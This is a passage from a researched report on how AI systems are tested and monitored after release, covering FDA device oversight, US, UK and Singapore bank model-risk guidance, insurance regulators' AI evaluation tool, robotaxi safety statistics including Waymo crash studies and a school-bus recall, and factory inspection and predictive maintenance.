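In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. It asked what people measure in use, how they monitor devices, which data they rely on, what prompts a closer look, how users affect performance, and what obstacles they face. The agency stressed that it was not proposing a policy change. Draft guidance from January 2025 had already recommended that developers have a plan for monitoring devices after release, according to MedTech Dive.

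Manufacturers answered that they didn't need new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus. They argue that the FDA's quality rules already require every device maker to gather feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. Olympus adds that manufacturers already collect device logs. The manufacturers say that a separate system for AI would duplicate this work and that its cost could keep useful products off the market.

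The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to adapt its adverse event reporting to AI. The current form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for problems such as drift, bias or invented output.

The existing rules work well for faults that users notice. But suppose a scanner upgrade makes the X-ray software miss 20% of collapsed lungs instead of 10%. Each radiologist sees an occasional miss, as before, and has no reason to complain. Only someone who counts the misses would see that they have doubled. The quality rules could require such a count, since they already mention monitoring and measurement, but they don't specify which measures an AI device needs or how often to take them. RAPS lists complaint handling and feedback among the most common problems that inspectors have found under the latest version of the rules. Those inspections cover devices of all kinds,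 but the findings weaken the case for relying on complaints.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Health Innovation Alliance also wants the FDA to keep its existing framework, but it accepts mandatory studies of high-risk devices after their release.

Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that the centre planned to finalise its guidance on managing AI throughout a device's life, according to MedTech Dive. In October, guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

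In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it again asks about monitoring after release. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports that approach but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

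The most concrete step, reported in December 2026, was an FDA contract for a system to track AI devices in use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that regulators have had no central way to follow the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices after hospitals install them.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Until such a system exists, the public record of failures consists mainly of recalls and adverse-event reports. A recall often means a software correction rather than the removal of a device. Researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical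 validation.

Early recalls suggest that some devices had faults from the start that better testing could have caught. The other 890 devices may work well, but some may have escaped recall because few hospitals use them or nobody measures their errors.

Adverse-event reports depend on someone connecting a harm with a device. If a model fails to flag a patient who then dies of sepsis, the staff may never learn that it should have given a warning. A 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. In 108 of them, AI might have contributed to the problem, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. Like the incident databases, these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't include the total number of cases.

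### Shared registries

A registry collects the same data from many hospitals, including the cases that went well, so it can supply the missing total number of cases. It also helps hospitals with few patients. With one month of data, a hospital that sees ten sepsis cases a month can measure a sensitivity of about 60% only to within 30 percentage points, and even with a year of data only to within nine. Fifty such hospitals pooling their data could measure it to within about four points in a month.

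The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI. Participating hospitals submit the AI's result for each scan, the finding in the radiologist's report, and details such as the type of scanner. Each hospital can then compare its figures with those of other hospitals that use the same product.

Comparing results across hospitals helps to locate a fault. Suppose X-ray software usually agrees with radiologists on 94% of scans, but at one hospital agreement falls to 88% in a month with 300 scans. The margin of error is under three points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the other hospitals still report 94%, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If agreement falls everywhere after an update, the hospitals should call the manufacturer.

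Agreement between radiologists and the software is only a proxy for the software's accuracy, as in the Utah prescribing pilot, because radiologists who see the software's result first may adopt its mistakes. To measure this effect, a hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's results.

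## Banks and insurers

Banks used statistical models to grant loans, value investments and measure risk long before modern AI, and their supervisors have asked for checks on those models since the 1990s. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The 2008 financial crisis showed that this guidance wasn't enough. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together (*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, 2026).

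In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It asked banks to review the design of each model, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The people who validate a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. They also need the skill to find its faults and enough influence to get it changed. The guidance calls review by such people "effective challenge".

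### One validation cycle for a credit model

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates the probability that a personal loan will default within a year. The bank first records the model's owner, purpose, data sources and known limits in its model inventory and gives the model a risk tier. This model goes in the top tier because the bank uses it to decide who gets $100 million of loans a year. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch goes in the bottom tier and gets a lighter check. The inventory also shows which models share a data source, since bad data from one source could affect several models at once.

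Next, a validator reviews the model's design. She checks whether the borrowers in the training data resemble today's applicants and whether there is a sensible reason to include each variable. She also changes the inputs slightly. If raising an applicant's income by 1% moves the predicted probability of default from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable.

She then back-tests the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes from a period the developers didn't use. The bank takes 10,000 loans, waits a year and counts the defaults in each risk band. The last column shows the range that should contain the count 95% of the time if the predictions are right and loans default independently. For n loans with a predicted probability p, the range is np ± 1.96 × √(np(1 − p)).

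| Band | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 33 | 28–52 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 58 | 45–75 |
| C | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 131 | 81–119 |
| D | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 118 | 100–140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.2% | 320 | 340 | 286–354 |

The total is within its range, but band C is not. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, the 31 extra defaults cost it $186,000.

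Loans don't default independently, so the true ranges are wider. In a recession, defaults might rise by a fifth in every band, which would raise band C's defaults to 120 even if the model still ranked borrowers perfectly. But a recession would have raised defaults in the other bands too, so the validator splits band C by how the customers applied. The 500 who came through a new broker's website had 55 defaults where the model predicted 25, while the other 1,500 had 76 where it predicted 75. The model gives broker customers the same risk as other customers, although they are riskier.

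A bank with a quarter as many loans would probably have missed this, because it would have had about 33 defaults in band C, inside a range of 15 to 35.

The validator also compares the model with a challenger, an alternative model that scores the same loans. She takes the 1,000 loans that each model scores as riskiest. The current model's list includes 118 of the 340 defaults, and the challenger's includes 136. There are 40 defaults only on the challenger's list and 22 only on the current model's. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Because of the selective-labels problem, the comparison covers only loans that the bank granted, so it doesn't show how well the challenger would score applicants whom the bank turned down.

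The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that close agreement between two models could give a bank false confidence in their accuracy. For example, two models trained on the same credit-bureau records may both misjudge a broker's customers.

After validation, the bank monitors the model and decides in advance what will trigger a response. The limits here are illustrative.

| Measure | Trigger | First step |
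|---|---|---|
| Population stability index of the scores | Above the bank's cut-off | Find out which applicants have changed |
| Borrowers who miss one of their first three payments | Above 3% for two months running | Compare risk bands and sales channels |
| Defaults in any band | Above the 95% range | Restrict lending in that band and call in the validator |
| Decisions that loan officers override | Above 5% in a month | Read the officers' reasons |

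Missed payments give an early warning, because defaults take a year to count. Loan officers' overrides can reveal gaps in the model's information. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, with a predicted default rate of 15%. If only eight default instead of the expected 30, the officers are using information that the model lacks, and the bank should find out what it is.

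Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year and to validate any material change. If a bank adds the sales channel as an input to its credit model, it should run the old and new versions on the same loans. If the new version doesn't predict defaults better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one.

### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It keeps effective challenge, the model inventory and the three parts of validation, and still expects banks to validate models they buy. A bank could run the whole cycle described above under either text.

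| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it addresses | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least yearly | As often as the model's purpose, changes and data call for |
| Validators' independence | Supported by separate reporting lines and by pay | Enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
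| Overrides and early warnings | Described in detail | Not discussed |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text also defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method. This excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets, and software that only follows fixed rules. The 2011 guidance had singled out spreadsheets that staff build themselves as particularly prone to errors.

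The guidance may still apply to a bank with $30 billion or less in assets if it relies on many models or complex ones, or if its activities go beyond ordinary community banking.

In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC attributes the change to supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. It also says that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and the OCC had found that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already told those banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate every model every year. A fixed routine can be a poor use of a small bank's time. For example, the bank may have too few defaults for a back-test to detect anything but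 a large error.

The revised guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote lets supervisors act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), also qualifies the statement, saying that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism. Before criticizing a bank for never back-testing its credit model, an examiner therefore has to show that the omission endangers the bank or breaks a law. Losses would make the danger easy to show, but the back-test would have been most useful a year or two before then.

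### The gap for generative AI and agents

The agencies excluded generative AI and agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a machine-learning credit model but not to a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Some systems combine both kinds of AI. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to the credit model, the guidance covers only the credit model. Back-testing the credit model would still detect serious reading errors, because they would make its default predictions wrong.

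The American Banker piece accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly and were slowing careful use of them, but objects that the regulators removed them without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance limits. Agents often work in chains, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input, so a mistake can spread and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The piece expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests and monitors such systems, without having told the bank what would count as a good answer.

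Despite the exclusion, banks must still control these tools, relying on their general risk management under the guidance. In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

The OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners on November 4. The framework ranks systems mainly by the harm they could do, how much they may do on their own and how closely people supervise them, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable requirements. It does suggest monitoring rare but harmful events as well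 as average performance.

In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Federal supervisors have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

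People still disagree about whether this is enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Those policies matter to Harker's argument because examiners' tools help only if examiners can press banks to fix the problems they find.

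### The UK and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own model-risk principles since May 2024. They cover banks allowed to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The five principles deal with identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a model's weaknesses. They resemble SR 11-7, but their definition of a model includes systems whose output isn't a number, so it can cover language models. Each bank must also make a senior manager responsible for overall model risk.

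The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, relies on its existing rules instead of writing special ones for AI. In its AI Live Testing programme, firms try out AI systems in real use with the regulator's support. The first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in late 2025. The programme lets the FCA observe systems at the stage when unexpected behaviour tends to appear, though firms that volunteer are probably better prepared than the rest.

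The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, with a 12-month transition period after they are finalised. The proposal covers all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and test and monitor it accordingly. The guidelines aren't law, but the authority can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. The US agencies, by contrast, have promised not to criticise a bank solely for disregarding their guidance.

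### Models that banks buy

In November 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 118 UK financial firms, 75% of which already used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly. The survey linked this lack of full understanding to models bought from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses of AI. However, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI. Firms rated their own understanding, and those that know little about a model may overestimate how well they understand it.

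The figures for agents are worse. American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report on companies in general. Nearly three-quarters planned to use autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

A supplier may refuse to show a bank its code or training data. The Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators still expect the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and data, and to check its results. The bank can check the results without the supplier's help, because a back-test needs only the model's predictions and the actual outcomes. But if the model fails the back-test, the bank may be unable to find out why or correct the model itself. It can add a margin to the scores, restrict the model's use or change supplier.

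### The insurance regulators' tool

US states regulate insurers, and they coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin that expects insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI, including testing and monitoring. Regulators then needed a way to find out what insurers were doing, so an NAIC working group wrote the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It consists of four sets of questions, which the law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists:

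- Exhibit A asks how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B asks how it governs AI, in a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data that the models use.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the AI evaluation tool in March 2026. They have used it in reviews of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in general inquiries, according to a summary by the NAIC (2026). Regulators don't have to use it. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, described it as a way to understand "what controls are in place" (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, 2025). The states have mostly questioned insurers based in their own states and compare notes weekly, according to the law firm Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind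 at the NAIC* (2026).

Insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the NAIC's pilot of its AI evaluation tool before it started, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (2025). The pilot was due to end in September, with a fifth version of the tool to follow for public comment, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, wrote in its blog post *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) that regulators had already renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and planned to refine it through October.

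The tool gives regulators a common starting point, but it relies on insurers' own answers. An insurer can report a sound governance process in Exhibit B and still use a fraud model that wrongly flags honest customers more often in one region than in others. To detect this, an examiner would need to know how many honest claims were made in each region and how many of them the model flagged, so the insurer would have to have recorded both.

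## Automated vehicles and factory machines

The maker of a driverless car can't wait for deaths to find out whether the car is safe, the way a bank can lend for a year, count the defaults and correct its model. Deaths are also so rare per mile that a test drive of any practical length would probably include none, even if the car were unsafe.

### The mileage argument

US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving when Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far a self-driving car would have to travel to show that it was no worse. Suppose its true rate were exactly 1.09. The chance of driving m miles without a death would then be

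e^(−1.09 × m / 100,000,000)

which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet that covers this distance without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. This is the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

Even a much safer car would probably fail this test. If its death rate were half the human rate, the fleet would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, the fleet would need to reach 435 million miles in total without a second to pass. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with the usual 5% and 20% risks of error, takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. The car's developers would have replaced the software many times by then.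 Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. A researcher who reworked the problem with colleagues objects to this in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He argues that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the miles add to the confidence people already had. But he agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, and how much the miles add depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

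The target also varies by place. Drivers on city streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, according to a Waymo post reprinted by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*. Boston's rate is about a third of the national average, so a fleet there would need about three times as many miles without a death as a fleet held to the national average.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, after about six years of carrying passengers. The company still considers fatal crashes too rare to compare its rate directly with that of human drivers. Injuries are far more common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Most comparisons therefore use injuries and airbag deployments.

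### Simulation, track tests and safety cases

Before release, developers focus their tests on dangerous situations that they set up themselves. In a simulation, they can make a child step out from behind a van at 20 distances, ten vehicle speeds and five levels of light, which gives 1,000 versions of one scene. They then repeat a few of these on a test track with a dummy. If the simulated car stops from 25 miles an hour in 14.5 metres but the real one needs 17, the simulated brakes are too good. The developers then can't trust any test at that speed that the simulated car passed with less than 2.5 metres to spare.

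*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates continuous traffic, so it can estimate a crash rate. A list of scenarios can't provide one, because nobody knows how often each scenario occurs or which ones are missing. The developers ran about 6,000 episodes with the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and measured one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. The module received perfect information about its surroundings, so this rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. Unrealistic traffic might partly explain the high rate, and only a comparison with real crashes could rule that out.

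A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, reasons to believe them and supporting evidence. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix on streets with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour. This depends on narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, that it stops safely if a sensor fails, and that staff notice new kinds of failure. Track tests might support the claim about pedestrians, and deliberately unplugging sensors might support the claim about sensor failure.

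UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but does not set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving. It also calls for indicators that would show, while the product is in use, that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the case assumes that a car will detect a pedestrian late and brake hard at most once in 100,000 miles, the operator should count those events. The writers of a safety case want approval and may collect only favourable evidence, so an independent reviewer should look for evidence that would disprove it.

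The United Nations' first rules for fully driverless vehicles take the same approach. The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, run an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and show that their test tools, including simulations, are credible. After release, they must continuously monitor and report the vehicles' performance (UN News, 2026). The draft required reports of "critical and significant occurrences" and a recorder for safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving.

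According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules can therefore cover situations that no fixed test includes, but two national authorities could judge the same safety case differently. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

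### The US crash-reporting order

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current terms, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. "Driver assistance" in the table means Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

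| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

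The deadlines run from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it has not verified the report. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

In May 2026, after considering 14 comments, NHTSA decided to keep these terms. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving and 3,700 involving driver assistance. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of mileage or near misses because they would add to companies' work and because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare systems.

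Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 2,450 incidents and found other problems with using the crash reports for research. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 incidents, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Operators collect any automated vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, so a tow is a poor measure of a crash's severity. Companies also classify driverless cars differently. Waymo reports them as having no operator, while its former competitor Cruise reported a remote operator. As a result, a researcher who selects "none" as the operator type for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

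### Waymo compared with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares the company's reported crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, regardless of fault.

| Crashes with | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
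|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The human benchmark combines police-reported crashes and mileage from 2023 with hourly traffic counts, because Waymo drives more than most people do late at night and in dense areas. For example, suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles by day and eight at night, and do 5% of their driving at night. Their average is 2.3. If a robotaxi does 25% of its driving at night, the fair human benchmark is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8, or 3.5.

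In the study, this adjustment raised the benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, depending on the outcome. Without it, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 69% to 75% lower than the benchmark, so the adjustment affects the size of the difference but not the conclusion that Waymo crashes less.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found that 22% met this test, including the "maybes". Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68%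 lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%).

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

The choice of benchmark also makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's website, which covers more recent driving, uses 6.71. Teoh and colleagues counted police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human benchmark by one calculation and 90% lower by the other.

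Critics raise several further objections:

- Many of the cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often reportable crashes injure someone. It can't explain the lower number of crashes.
- The average human driver is a low bar. Streetsblog USA (2026) makes this point in its headline, and Teoh and colleagues accept that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would answer a different question, and Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller.
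- The results apply to one company on certain roads. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Both studies also left freeways out of the human benchmark.
- Robotaxis may add traffic. If they drive many extra miles to reach passengers, a lower rate per mile prevents fewer crashes than it seems to.

Comparing kinds of crashes doesn't require mileage data, so it can include other operators. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a whole are in each position equally often. Jang found that automated vehicles were struck about eight times for every time they struck another car. This could mean that they rarely run into others, or that they brake in ways that get them hit, but their movements just before impact showed no sign of such braking. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing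 into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes and found many serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway.

Jang also found that a language model made errors when sorting the crashes. The contact points on the vehicles showed that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Operators write the crash descriptions, and the model followed their framing despite being instructed to use only the contact points. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to identify the striking vehicle.

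These studies took months of work on old data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage by month and place, and NHTSA to mark one complete record for each crash.

### The school-bus recall

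Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash data. In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. US drivers must stop for such a bus because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses had been recording the same fault, and by late November the district had reported 19 cases since the school year began in August. Nobody was hurt, and since the cars hit nothing, the crash-reporting order didn't require a report.

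Waymo changed its software, but the district said five of the cases had happened in November, after the company told it about an update. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. This kind of recall is a software update with a legal record, and the cars don't have to visit a workshop. The district then reported further violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

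The district's cameras revealed the fault, as a near-miss report would have, and also showed whether the software update had fixed it. If an update had no effect and violations continued at the earlier rate of about 1.5 a week, there would still be a 22% chance of one week without violations and a 5% chance of two in a row. An operator should therefore monitor the vehicles for at least two school weeks before considering such a fault fixed, and should first run the updated software on recordings of every known case.

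### Inspection and maintenance in factories

Factories use cameras and image models to find defective parts. Unlike road fleets and hospitals, they can repeat the same physical test every morning. Suppose a factory makes 20,000 bearings a day, of which 100 are defective. Its inspection model catches 95 of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, or 199. Over several months, the lamp above the line dims, and the model starts to classify shadows as dents. It now rejects 4% of the good bearings, or 796. At $2 each, the extra rejects cost about $1,200 a day.

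Dimmer light could also hide scratches. The model would then reject fewer bearings, which would look like an improvement until customers complained. To detect this, staff can pick 50 bearings at random each morning from a larger stock with known defects and run them past the camera. If they stop the line when the model misses seven or more, they will have a false alarm about once in 85 mornings. If the share of defects caught falls from 95% to 80%, they have a 90% chance of noticing on the first morning. They can also photograph a grey card at the same time to check whether the light has changed. If it has, they can replace the lamp instead of retraining the model on dark pictures.

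Developers can test for this before installation. MVTec, a German machine-vision company, included images taken under changed lighting in a public set of inspection tests in 2025. A factory can photograph its own parts with the lamp turned down or the camera slightly out of focus, and can photograph parts made of metal from a new supplier. If the new metal is shinier, every good part may look unusual to the model, which then needs new examples of good parts.

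Predictive maintenance uses measurements such as vibration, temperature and pressure to estimate when a machine will fail. The truck maker Scania published data for a 2016 contest on faults in trucks' air-pressure systems and set the costs at 10 for an unnecessary check and 500 for a missed fault. At those costs, checking a truck lowers the expected cost if its chance of a fault is more than about 2%. The test data covered 16,000 trucks, 375 with the fault. Checking none would have cost 187,500, and checking all of them 156,250 in unnecessary checks. The winning model would have led to 542 unnecessary checks and nine missed faults, for a total cost of 9,920.

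Such savings last only as long as the sensors stay accurate. For a 2012 paper on sensor drift, Vergara and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, repeatedly exposed 16 chemical sensors to six known gases over three years. A model trained on the early readings became much less accurate on later ones because the sensors' responses to the same gases had changed. This laboratory experiment involved no repair costs, but at Scania's prices, drift that made the winning model miss 30 more faults would raise its total cost by 15,000, to two and a half times the original figure.

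Like a hospital warning, a correct maintenance alarm looks false when the part is replaced in time, because the failure never happens. But a mechanic can disassemble the old part and check it for wear. Recording the result for every replacement provides reliable outcomes for the model at little extra cost.

### Machinery under EU law

Most inspection models fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council narrows "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Its recitals exclude systems that serve only to improve performance, automate work or control quality in ways unrelated to safety. The definition therefore covers a camera that stops a press when a hand comes near, but not one that sorts scratched bearings. A model that detects cracks in brake discs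 is harder to classify, because it checks quality to prevent accidents.

The amendment also moves machinery, including the press, from the AI Act's direct requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. The AI requirements under that regulation must reflect the AI Act's duties on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. A manufacturer designing a press already knows that it will need operating data from its customers, but not yet which data or in what form. It can prepare by building a log of every emergency stop and sensor fault into the press, and by securing access to that log in its sales contracts.

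## Does testing and monitoring make AI more trustworthy?

Testing and monitoring make AI systems more trustworthy only if they find faults, people fix those faults, and the fixes reduce harm. Similarly, a log of emergency stops makes a factory press safer only if someone reads it, then finds and repairs the fault. Customers and staff also have to trust each system about as much as it deserves, or they will rely on bad systems and ignore good ones.

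Small losses at each step of monitoring and repair add up. Suppose monitoring finds 80% of a system's faults, staff try to repair 70% of those in time to prevent much damage, and 90% of the repairs work. Then only about half of all faults (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) are successfully repaired in time.

### Finding and fixing faults

People who look for faults in AI systems often find them, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. It is harder to say how many faults a particular monitoring tool finds. In a 2026 literature review, Naveed and colleagues counted 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool and sorted them by the evidence they offer.

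| Evidence that the approach works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
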